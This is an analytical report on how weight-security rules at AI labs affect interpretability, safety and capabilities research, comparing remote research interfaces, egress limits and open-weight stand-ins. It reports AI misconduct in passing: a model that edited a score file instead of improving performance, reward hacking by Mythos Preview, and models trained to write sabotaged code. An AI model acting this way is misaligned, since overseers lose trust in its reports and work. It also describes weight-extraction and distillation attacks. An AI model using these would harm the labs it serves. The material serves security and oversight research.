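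Other parts of the project used the remaining kinds of access. Gurnee and colleagues studied two models that had been deliberately trained to have flaws, including one that tended to write sabotaged code. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" when this model began answering an ordinary coding request, and nothing similar in an unmodified model. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which flaw they were looking for.

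The team also read the weights of Claude's attention heads, which carry information from one token to later ones, to find the 1 percent of heads in the relevant layers that were best at passing on the lens's directions. When they switched those heads off, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had inserted into its activations fell from 54 to 9 percent. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce it. Besides reading the weights to choose the heads, the team had to change activations to run the experiment.

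Routine use of the lens requires much less access. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to cases from Anthropic's pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed the word "manipulation". Once someone has built the lens for a model, a reading like this requires only activations and a fixed piece of software. In this case, anyone reading the transcript could also have seen the false values, so the lens mainly added evidence about whether the model had made an honest mistake.

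Code approval can also slow the development of a method more than its use. The team explored prompts with an interactive viewer, which shows the lens's top words for every token and layer and lets the researcher track chosen words through the model. Security staff could approve such a viewer once, and researchers could then use it on any number of prompts. But to develop the lens, the team compared five ways of computing it, each with two ways of averaging. If every new version needed a day's approval, the team would wait ten days in total to try all ten one after another, or one day if it submitted them together.

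## What access to a model capabilities and product work need

The third premise is that capabilities research needs less deep access than safety research, and less access to the newest models. Training changes a model's weights, but the training job and the engineer who starts it need different permissions. The job may rewrite every weight thousands of times while the engineer only watches a graph. How much a restriction slows the engineer depends on how often the job's code has to change and whether the model is worth stealing.

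| Work | What people do with the strongest models' weights | What a day's delay does |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Start the job, watch it and step in when it fails | Little before the start, but it can idle thousands of chips after a failure |
| Reinforcement learning | Write tasks, rewards and training code, which usually runs beside the weights | Little to one long run, a lot to a series of short trials |
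| Architecture experiments | Usually nothing, because they train new, small models | Nothing until a design moves to a large run |
| Efficiency and low-level code | Usually test on early versions of a model, sometimes on the final one | Postpones each improvement, while other work continues |
| Data work | Prepare text, prompt a model to write or grade some of it, read scores | Little |
| Product work | Send prompts and read answers | May postpone a release |

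### Work on models that aren't worth stealing

AI companies spend most of their research computing on work other than the training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that those runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, computer-generated training data and unreleased models. These estimates don't show how many of the experiments involved models worth stealing, but many of the experiments were probably small.

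A researcher with an idea for a new architecture typically trains several small models that differ in one respect, compares their errors in predicting text, and tries the best design at a larger size. The researcher needs very deep access to these models, since their own code defines them. But a thief gains little from a small experimental model, so the work can happen outside a weight enclave. The design may still be a valuable secret, which the laboratory has to protect in other ways.

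Pretraining researchers also experiment mostly on small models. Even a large model starts with random weights and becomes worth stealing only as it trains. Performance engineers, who make models train and run faster, can usually work with an early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), because the speed of most calculations depends on the size of the matrices and hardly at all on the numbers in them. Interpretability researchers often can't, because an early checkpoint lacks the behaviour they need to explain. Engineers who round weights to fewer bits may also need the finished model to measure how much accuracy it loses.

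Data workers collect, filter and rewrite text. They may use a strong model to grade or write some of it, which requires only sending prompts and reading answers. They then check a training job's scores to see whether the new data helped. A product engineer who connects a model to an email program needs even less access. But some teams with "product" in their job description train models. OpenAI's job advertisement *Agent Post-Training, Context Research* describes a team that decides what the company's next agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) should be able to do, builds the training signal that teaches them, and runs the experiments. That team needs the same access as other reinforcement learning researchers.

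### Shlegeris's estimates

The most specific guesses about how laboratory researchers use weights are in *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control*, which Buck Shlegeris published in October 2025 through Redwood Research. He heads Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they try to. He guesses that 90 percent of the researchers at frontier laboratories whose work involves fine-tuning do it by running scripts on machines with access to the weights. He is an informed outsider and cites no survey.

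Even so, he thinks most research and engineering at these companies, perhaps the vast majority, could continue without direct access to dangerous weights. He suggests counting weights as dangerous if their model is more capable than any available when he wrote.

| Research | Access it needs, according to Shlegeris |
|---|---|
| Most work on reinforcement learning algorithms, new training tasks and how training affects a model's personality | A training interface that hides the weights |
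| Pretraining, performance engineering and new optimizers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes) | Closer access, but only to small models or early checkpoints |
| Rounding weights to fewer bits | Perhaps closer access to the final model |
| Interpretability and other work on model internals | Detailed access to the newest models |

The interface he had in mind was Tinker, a commercial service that lets researchers train a model with their own methods without direct access to its weights. He discloses that Redwood had early access to Tinker. He warns that such an interface might use computing power less efficiently than direct access, which matters a great deal to people who train models for a living.

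His two estimates describe different situations. Suppose a laboratory bans scripts on machines that hold weights, and the exceptions it grants make the affected steps take three times as long. If both reinforcement learning and interpretability researchers spend half their time on those steps, projects in both fields will take twice as long. Now suppose the laboratory builds a good training interface, so that the ban affects only 10 percent of a reinforcement learning project. That project takes 1.2 times as long as it did originally, while the interpretability project still takes twice as long. (These numbers are invented.)

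So Shlegeris's breakdown supports Braun's claim for a laboratory that already has a well-designed interface, but not for laboratories as he describes them today, where a sudden ban would stop most fine-tuning for any purpose. Even with the interface, a ban wouldn't hold up all safety research. Alignment researchers who train flaws into models could use the interface, just as capabilities researchers could, so the delay would fall mainly on interpretability researchers.

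### The case that capabilities research loses more

Training jobs constantly copy and move weights, which weight security is meant to limit. In reinforcement learning, one group of machines runs the model on tasks, and another uses the results to adjust the weights. The second group then sends the new weights to the first after every step. In the system that *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes, each transfer moves about 260 gigabytes and takes 15 to 18 seconds. Under the hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day from the previous section, it would take 26 days. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports a faster system that updates models with up to a trillion weights in 1.3 seconds.

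Both groups of machines therefore have to be inside the same enclave, and security staff have to approve the software that connects them. The transfers also make theft harder to notice, because large movements of weights between machines are normal.

Pretraining jobs also produce copies of the weights. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save a checkpoint after every training step and keep backups in other machines' memory. A checkpoint also contains the optimizer's records, which take up six times as much space as the weights with a common optimizer, so a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model is about 14 terabytes. Engineers need these copies because large runs fail often. According to *MoFa* (2025), Meta's training run for the largest Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. *L4* (2025)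 reports that 74.1 percent of the 428 failures it examined occurred after the training steps had begun, when the machines already held partly trained weights.

People also interrupt runs on purpose. Wan and colleagues counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance over three months, and 17.3 percent of the incidents were manual restarts to change code or data. Engineers can't work out all of these changes in advance on a small model, because settings that work well in small tests are often not the best at full scale, and some errors appear only at full scale. Breakdowns and deliberate changes split one job on 1,000 GPUs into 28 runs within 10 days.

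This weakens the earlier example, which assumed that a 30-day training run needed only one approval, so a one-day wait made it only about 3 percent longer. If each of the 27 restarts at ByteDance had needed a day's approval, 10 days of training would have taken 37. Leaving 9,600 GPUs idle for a day would also cost between about $350,000 and $690,000, at the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume.

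Most restarts wouldn't need new approval. If a machine breaks, the same approved code can restart from the last checkpoint on a replacement. In 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs, automatically removing a faulty machine resolved 33 percent of failures, and trying again resolved another 23 percent. Software can also handle some problems with the training itself. The system in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) skips an update that causes a sudden jump in the model's errors and feeds the same data back in later.

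ByteDance already delays many code changes. The job stops immediately for urgent fixes, but less critical changes wait until the next failure or until a time limit, such as 24 hours, runs out. Security staff could review a change during that wait without adding delay. A day-long approval process would therefore do the most damage when a run has stopped and can't restart without new code.

The largest runs are also the hardest to move when a laboratory tightens its security. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller experiments are easier to move. When OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to stricter environments that month, Astra-class computing fell the next week, but greater use of other models made up for about 85 percent of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). That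 figure covers only reinforcement learning workloads and measures computing rather than results. It suggests that many researchers found something else to run, but the delayed Astra experiments may have been the ones they most wanted.

### Access for AI agents

AI agents now do much of this work, so access rules have to cover them too. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Staff there reported that agents were especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and one team stopped holding its help sessions for researchers. Agents still needed help with longer tasks, and a human had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours.

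An agent can repair a crashed training job overnight only if it may log in to the machines and run code there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Agents also rely on tools and network connections, and OpenAI's stricter rules for work on Astra limited both, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

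Waiting for approval also slows work proportionally more when agents do it. An hour's wait makes preparing an experiment 1.5 times as long if a person needs two hours for it, but 7 times as long if an agent needs 10 minutes. A rule that keeps agents away from the weights would do more harm to whichever field relies on agents more. OpenAI's figures don't show which field that is, because they don't separate safety from capabilities research.

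### How researchers learn from each experiment

The strongest reason to expect interpretability to suffer more is that its researchers often need to get much more data out of the server. A training experiment often returns only a few numbers, such as the model's error at each step and its final scores. An error curve with 100,000 points, at 4 bytes each, is 400 kilobytes, which the egress-limited server in RAND's example could release in an hour. The same server would need more than five years to release the activations for one million tokens in the previous section's example, which are 20 gigabytes.

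The security team can also list the training job's outputs before it starts, allowing the job to report the error, the size of the gradients and how busy the chips are, and blocking everything else. An interpretability researcher tracing how a model reached an answer can't list the outputs in advance, because the layer or token to examine next depends on what the last reading showed. If each approval takes an hour, the training experiment needs one and takes an extra hour, while a session that needs approval for each of 30 readings in a row takes 30 extra hours.

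Some capabilities work, however, is much more like the interpretability session. When a training job hangs, its machines stop making progress and may write nothing to their logs for 30 minutes or more. Engineers then have to find out what each process was doing, form a guess and test it. Wan and colleagues report one such hang that took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another case, a GPU occasionally made calculation errors without warning, and the team needed more than 8 hours of testing to identify it. Nobody could have listed all the necessary checks beforehand, and the engineers needed access to machines from a job that held weights.

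But they seldom need to read the weights. One of ByteDance's tests gives every machine a reference model with preset weights and the same structure as the real one, runs a single training step, and checks whether all the outputs match exactly. ByteDance can also postpone the diagnosis. When an evaluation hung, its system removed six suspect machines and restarted training on spares. Tests over several days then traced the problem to two of the six. Interpretability researchers can't postpone their question in this way, because answering it is their work.

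Training can also fail because the model learns the wrong thing. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after noticing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The diagnosis was open-ended, but the signs Anthropic describes were all in the model's written output. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks. This work served both safety and capabilities, and most of it probably required less access than tracing a circuit does.

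Large batches of automated safety tests are an exception in the other direction, because they need no more back-and-forth than an ordinary training experiment. Researchers plan them in advance and get back a table of scores, so a single approval can cover thousands of tests. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) gives an idea of how such jobs run, using 2023 records from Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one of the lab's two clusters, evaluation made up 92.9 percent of the jobs but used 0.8 percent of the computing power. Most of these jobs needed fewer than four GPUs, and staff typically submitted them in batches.

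The evaluation jobs were of all kinds, and the records don't show how many concerned safety. Although these jobs were small, they waited longer for computing power than any other type, because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining. If safety tests are treated the same way elsewhere, a team that runs them may lose more time waiting for GPUs than it loses to restrictions on the weights.

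## Whether researchers can study a model without touching its weights

A remote research interface runs a researcher's requests on the machines that hold the weights and sends back only the results. Laboratories already use the simplest kind, a central server that answers prompts. In his post for Redwood Research, Shlegeris writes that researchers are thrilled to use such servers instead of running the model themselves. Training and interpretability research need more than prompting. An interface that added only training would leave interpretability researchers without the access they need, as in the previous section's example, so the comparison between safety and capabilities research depends on whether a laboratory can build one that supports interpretability too.

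### How Tinker keeps researchers' code away from the weights

The AI company Thinking Machines launched Tinker, its training service, in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as a way to fine-tune models through simple Python calls while the company manages the GPUs and checkpoints. Tinker offers only open-weight models, which anyone can download, but a laboratory could use the same design to let researchers fine-tune a model whose weights it keeps secret.

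The researcher's program stays on the researcher's own computer and sends the server five kinds of request:

1. Create a LoRA, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The LoRA stays on the server.
2. Run `forward_backward`. The server runs the model on some examples, measures the error with a formula that the researcher chooses (the loss), and works backwards to find how each number in the LoRA should change.
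3. Run `optim_step`, which makes those changes.
4. Run `sample`, which returns answers from the modified model.
5. Download the finished LoRA.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a matrix *W* in the model unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, LoRA trains only 320,000 numbers, or 0.32 percent as many.

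Suppose a researcher wants to test a new reward for programming problems. The program calls `sample` to get 16 attempts at a problem, tests them on the researcher's own machine and gives each a reward. It then sends the attempts and rewards to `forward_backward`, calls `optim_step`, and starts again. The researcher may rewrite the reward code ten times in an afternoon without needing approval from security staff, because the code never runs on the machines that hold the weights.

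Even a newly invented loss can stay outside. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient of a loss *L* with respect to the LoRA's numbers θ is

∂*L*/∂θ = Σ (∂*L*/∂ℓ*ᵢ*) · (∂ℓ*ᵢ*/∂θ)

where ℓ*ᵢ* is the score the model gave to token *i*. The first factor depends only on the scores, so the researcher's computer can calculate it. The second depends on the weights, so the server calculates it. The server may have to run the model forward a second time to do this, which adds about half to the computation in each LoRA training step.

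According to Shlegeris, these calls are enough for most of the usual ways to train a finished model, including supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines reports that a group at Berkeley ran a custom reinforcement learning loop with several agents that used tools, and that Redwood trained a 32-billion-weight model on AI control tasks. Tinker isn't designed for pretraining or new architectures.

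Shlegeris's doubt about efficiency is mainly that each training step needs a couple of trips across the network. If two trips take a tenth of a second, they add 1 percent to a step that takes 10 seconds, but 20 percent to one that takes half a second. On the other hand, researchers who train separate LoRAs can share one running copy of the model, which saves a lot of computing power. The interface could also support training all the weights, but then each researcher would need a separate copy and the saving would disappear.

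A researcher could still try to break into the server, or use permitted requests to secretly train the model to misbehave. Shlegeris thinks defending the server is far easier than policing people who already have the weights, but he says nobody knows whether a laboratory can reliably detect the secret training. He would count the interface as a big success even if 10 percent of researchers still needed direct access, because security staff could then watch those few more closely. If most of that 10 percent worked on interpretability, interpretability researchers would be monitored most closely.

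### How NNsight runs an experiment inside a remote model

Researchers can't read or change activations through Tinker's calls, but they can with NNsight, a free software library. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service built to work with NNsight, hosts large open-weight models and runs researchers' experiments on them. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents the two as a way to give full access to a model's internals without giving users the weights. Many researchers can share one running copy of a model, and the design is also meant to suit companies that want to offer such access commercially.

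NNsight extends PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. The researcher writes what looks like ordinary PyTorch code. Before anything runs on the model, NNsight turns the code into what *NNsight and NDIF* calls an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points in the model where they apply. The server checks that the graph contains only permitted operations, then runs them as part of the model's computation.

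For example, a researcher might run a two-part experiment to test whether a direction in a model's activations makes the model express more doubt.

First, the researcher needs to find the direction. The researcher collects 100 hesitant answers and 100 confident ones, and writes code to record the activations *h* at layer 20 for the last token of each answer, average each group, and subtract:

*v* = average of *h* (hesitant) − average of *h* (confident)

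The server does the averaging, so the researcher downloads only *v*, which is 20 kilobytes (10,000 activations of 2 bytes each). Downloading all 200 lists to average them locally would have taken 4 megabytes.

Next, the researcher asks the model 50 new questions at four strengths, α = 0, 2, 4 and 8. The graph for each strength contains these steps:

1. Run the model up to layer 20.
2. Take the activations *h* and add α*v*.
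3. Put the result back and run the remaining layers.
4. Save the answer.

If each answer has 300 tokens, the 200 answers take up about 120 kilobytes as text. The whole experiment sends out 140 kilobytes. The server in RAND's example, which is limited to 400 kilobytes an hour, could release that in 21 minutes, but would have needed 10 hours for the 200 lists of activations alone. If the answers at α = 8 turn into nonsense, the researcher can change one number and send the graph again. The check might take seconds if it is automatic, or a day if a person does it.

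The evidence for this design has a serious gap, because NDIF hosts open-weight models. Its users have no reason to steal weights they can download, so years of trouble-free use would be weak evidence that the checks could stop a dishonest employee from stealing a secret model's weights.

### Whether two operations would be enough

A laboratory could offer something much simpler than a general graph of operations. In most language models, the layers pass along a running list of activations, the residual stream, and each layer adds its own contribution to it:

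*h* (after the layer) = *h* (before the layer) + the layer's contribution

An interface could let researchers do only two things: read the residual stream and add a fixed vector to it. That would be enough for probes and most steering, and researchers could train sparse autoencoders on the recorded activations. These methods make up a large part of recent interpretability research. The interface couldn't support work that copies the patterns inside attention heads from one prompt to another, which was more common in the past.

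*vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK government's code repository, already works roughly this way. It adds two main options to vLLM, a popular program for running language models. One returns the residual stream, and the other adds a steering direction. When its developers generated 1,000 answers with a 30-billion-weight model and recorded one layer's activations for every token, the tool ran about 20 percent slower than vLLM alone. They also evaluated three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-weight model, in under four and a half minutes, using four machines with four GPUs each.

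Speed is one of the main concerns with any interface for activations. A server usually processes many people's requests together in one batch. If a researcher's own computer had to calculate each change to the activations, the server would have to wait for it. With 20 milliseconds to generate a token and 50 for the trip across the network, an answer would take 3.5 times as long, and everyone else in the batch might have to wait too. *vLLM-Lens* avoids this by doing the additions to the activations on the server. It also tracks whose request is whose within the batch, so one researcher's steering doesn't affect another's answers. NNsight also does its calculations where the model runs, but the version that the *vLLM-Lens* developers tested was 10.6 times slower than their tool. They expected a planned version to close most of that gap. They ran all the tests on the cluster they had optimised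 their own software for, and they didn't test NNsight's remote service.

The volume of data is a harder problem. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, modified a similar server to collect 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large open-weight model. At 20 kilobytes each, they would fill 60 terabytes, so the interface would also have to store activations and train sparse autoencoders where the model runs, which would make it much more complex than an interface with two operations.

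Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens shows where a read-and-add interface would fall short. Researchers could have used it to apply a finished lens but not to build one, which takes gradients. Nor could they have run the blackmail experiment in the same way. To remove a direction *d* of length 1 from the activations, they would have to compute

*h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*

and the amount to subtract depends on *h*, which is different for every token. Adding a fixed list of numbers can't do this. The laboratory could add removal as a third operation, then gradients, then a way to switch off attention heads. But every addition gives security staff more to check, and two features that are safe separately may be unsafe together.

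The table compares what the three designs could support if a laboratory offered them for a restricted model.

| Method | Training calls, as in Tinker | Reading and adding only | Checked graph, as in NNsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a flaw | Yes | No | Perhaps, if it allows training |
| Probes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Steering | No | Yes, but not removal of a direction | Yes |
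| Sparse autoencoders | No | Yes, with storage beside the model | Yes, with storage beside the model |
| Circuit tracing | No | No | Mostly, if it allows gradients |
| Weight analysis | No | No | Only if it exposes the weights |

A read-and-add interface would therefore work well for applying established methods but poorly for inventing new ones. How much this matters depends on how a team divides its time. In the previous section's invented example, reinforcement learning projects with a good training interface took 1.2 times as long as before, while interpretability projects took twice as long. If a second interface let the interpretability team do a share *c* of its restricted steps at normal speed, its projects would take 2 − *c* times as long. The interface would have to cover four fifths of those steps for interpretability projects to take only 1.2 times as long too. A team that mostly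 monitors models with finished probes might easily reach that share, but one that develops new ways to trace circuits probably wouldn't.

### What a model's outputs reveal about its weights

Everything a model returns depends on its weights and so contains some information about them. A written answer contains little, because at each step the model reduces thousands of scores for possible next words to one chosen word. The scores contain more information, and the activations contain even more.

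Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary customer access to an API can expose part of a model's weights. For under $20, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, except for a mathematically unavoidable ambiguity. They also worked out how many activations GPT-3.5 Turbo has per token and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The final layer is unusually exposed because it turns activations into word scores with a single matrix multiplication. They did not recover the other layers, so their results were not enough to run a copy of any of the models.

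Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. The defences they discuss include restricting which features customers can combine and adding noise to the scores. Similar restrictions would do more harm in an interpretability interface, because noise that a customer may hardly notice in the scores could hide a faint signal that a researcher is looking for in the activations.

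A researcher who could read the residual stream before and after a layer would see exactly what that layer contributed to each token. That is much more than customers could see in 2024, and it makes the layer easier to imitate. An egress limit still helps, because nobody can learn more about the exact weights than the outgoing data can hold. If researchers can take out only 20 gigabytes a year, they can get at most 1 percent of a 2-terabyte model each year, whatever requests they make.

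But a thief may not need the exact weights. Thiergart and colleagues list a protected model's outputs among the assets to guard, because someone could use them to reverse engineer the model or to distill it, which means training another model to imitate it. At 2 bytes per token, 20 gigabytes could hold 10 billion tokens of the model's answers, a very large training set for an imitator. Anyone who can send prompts and keep the answers poses this risk, so it isn't a special reason to refuse access to interpretability researchers. Their interface does need its own limits, such as a cap on how many layers one person may record, or a rule that researchers may export only averages, probes and other finished results.

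### How to check an experiment that nobody has run before

Checking each operation separately won't stop an attacker who leaks data by combining operations that are harmless on their own. Thiergart and colleagues report that current AI chips can't prevent this either. One possible remedy is a chip that checks the whole sequence of tasks against an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. The laboratory could instead merge many small operations into a few large programs, called fused kernels, and verify that these can't leak data alone or together. This doesn't depend on chip makers, but it may be more complicated for the laboratory.

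Thiergart and colleagues list among their *Open Questions* whether either mechanism would work in practice and how low the bandwidth cap must be to prevent theft. Checking whole sequences of operations looks hardest for interpretability. A model that answers prompts repeats the same sequence billions of times, and a training job repeats its own at every step, so a laboratory could verify each sequence once. But an interpretability researcher may need a new sequence for every experiment. Fused kernels would suit a read-and-add interface well, since it offers everyone the same few operations, but would suit NNsight's graphs poorly.

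How much time the interface saves also depends on whether the laboratory treats a graph as code or as data. If every graph counts as new code, the draft standard's signing rule applies to each one, so a researcher who sends 30 in a day needs 30 signatures and the interface saves hardly any time. If the laboratory signs the program that reads the graphs and treats the graphs as data, like prompts, the researcher can send as many as the server will accept. Security staff would have good reason to hesitate over treating graphs as data, because a graph specifies what the machine calculates, and a sufficiently flexible graph is effectively a program. They could compromise by automatically accepting short graphs made from a fixed list of operations and reviewing the rest by hand.

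Frontier laboratories publish little about their internal research tools, so it is hard to know how many have interfaces like these. When Shlegeris wrote about Tinker in October 2025, he hoped that laboratories would build similar services for their own staff, and he admitted that many of their employees had known about such designs before he did. Anthropic had described Garcon, a remote tool for interpretability, in 2021. Garcon ran the model on a server while researchers worked from notebooks (interactive coding pages) and attached their own Python functions to points inside the model. This was convenient for studying models too large for one machine, but the researchers' code still ran beside the weights. To make a tool like Garcon protect the weights, a laboratory would have to replace those functions with a list of permitted operations, and its interpretability researchers could no longer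 run experiments that the list didn't cover.

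## Whether smaller and open-weight models can stand in for restricted ones

If no interface to a restricted model allows an experiment, researchers may still be able to run it on a stand-in, such as a smaller or older model from their own laboratory or an open-weight model from another company. An open-weight model needs no protection from theft, and a laboratory's own older model needs much less once anyone can download a better one. If experiments on stand-ins give the same results as they would on the newest models, safety research can avoid most of the restrictions.

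Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, thought substitute models might work for research that needs the deepest access. They wrote that mechanistic interpretability requires a model's weights and architecture, but perhaps not those of the latest and most sensitive models. They added that researchers can develop tests for dangerous behaviour through an API. On this view, few projects need both deep access and a new model.

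Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is a prominent statement of the opposite view. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* quotes a passage from it that gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. Critics call this an excuse to build ever more capable AI for profit and status, but the technical case doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. A monitor that catches a weak model hiding sabotage may miss a stronger model that hides it better, so researchers have to test monitoring and oversight methods on the strongest model available. Ho and colleagues also wrote when interpretability researchers rarely worked on the largest models.

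### How far open models trail closed ones

In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it wins in as few as 5 percent of randomly resampled versions of the data. The gap grows to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

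The gap between open-weight and closed models varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about 7 months for a test of furniture assembly from photographs. In July 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a gap of 4 to 7 months in cyber. Mozilla, a non-profit that promotes open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects that a single number doesn't show which capabilities it covers.

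The latest general figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones is from December 2026, by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. He compares each open model on its release day with the first closed model that had scored as high. Most lags were between two and six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026), a Japanese summary of his results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on his list, was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by 3 December. His method tends to give shorter lags than Epoch's, which also counts the days between releases.

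All these figures probably understate how far open models lag behind the best models inside laboratories. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The comparisons also leave out models that laboratories haven't released. *Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, guesses that publicly released models will lag 3 to 6 months behind the best internal ones. Added to Epoch's four months, that would put the best open model 7 to 10 months behind the one a safety team most wants to study.

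### What a benchmark score leaves out

Two models with the same score may reach their answers differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and compared their activations. Their measure was

CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where *X* and *Y* are tables of two models' activations with one row per problem, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is close to 1 if the two models treat the same problems as similar to each other, and close to 0 if their patterns are unrelated.

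Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models apparently represented the questions in similar ways but produced their answers differently. Findings about how a stand-in represents a prompt are therefore more likely to hold for the restricted model than findings about how the stand-in produces its answer.

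Even in the early layers, much of the similarity may come from the architecture rather than from training. Models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models.

A laboratory's secret architecture could also differ from that of any open model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted interpretability techniques from transformers, the standard architecture for language models, to other designs "with varying success". An open model also hasn't been trained with the laboratory's own tasks and rewards, so it may lack the unwanted behaviors that those rewards encouraged.

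A smaller model that the laboratory trained in the same way would avoid some of these problems. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to release small "analog" versions of their closed models to outside researchers. A laboratory could give such a model to its own safety team with less risk. The laboratory would still have to check that the small model has the behaviour being studied, because some behaviour may appear only in larger models.

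### Whether findings carry over from one model to another

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) built interpretability tools on one open model and tried them on another. They did this for 110 pairs drawn from 11 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. One tool was a refusal direction, which is a model's average activations on harmful requests minus its average activations on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.

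A direction from one model means nothing in another until someone translates it. The researchers ran both models on the same prompts and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. They passed the refusal direction through the map, added the result to the second model, and calculated

*R* = (*E*(carried) − *E*₀) / (*E*(native) − *E*₀)

where *E*₀ is the refusal rate without any direction, *E*(native) the rate with the second model's own direction, and *E*(carried) the rate with the imported one. If these rates were 2, 82 and 42 percent, *R* would be 50 percent. The researchers did the same for a tool that picks the correct answer to multiple-choice questions, using accuracy instead of refusal.

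| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Science questions | Questions about common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the kind the tool is for | 102% | 88% | 98% |

(A negative value means that the imported tool did worse than no tool.)

Model size hardly mattered. A refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter model recovered 101 percent of the refusal effect in a 70-billion-parameter model. Using 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to raise the average recovery from 54 to 102 percent. Random directions recovered at most 1 percent.

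The choice of prompts matters because of how the map is fitted. The method shrinks its estimate in each direction by a factor of

*s* / (*s* + λ)

where *s* is how much the activations vary in that direction across the prompts, and λ is a fixed penalty that prevents overfitting. If *s* is nine times λ, 90 percent of the direction survives. If *s* is a ninth of λ, only 10 percent does. Mathematics problems give a model little reason to refuse, so a map fitted on them learns almost nothing about refusal.

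Armstrong and colleagues' method still needs activations from the restricted model, but only a small number. A map fitted on only 512 harmful and harmless prompts recovered 101 percent of the refusal effect. If each prompt produced 10,000 activations, the restricted model's share of the data would be about 10 megabytes, which the server in RAND's example could release in 26 hours. An interface that let researchers read activations and add to them would be enough to fit the map and test the direction. Researchers could therefore develop a tool on an open model, without a security review, and use the restricted model only briefly.

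This approach works best for behaviour that researchers already know how to provoke. Researchers looking for an unfamiliar kind of deception might not know which prompts to include. The largest models in the study also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to a frontier model.

Other attempts have gone worse. Armstrong and colleagues cite Syed (2026), who transferred a direction linked to misaligned behaviour across four model families. It changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Researchers also make stand-ins, known as model organisms, by training a flaw into a model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results from such models depend strongly and unpredictably on how they were trained.

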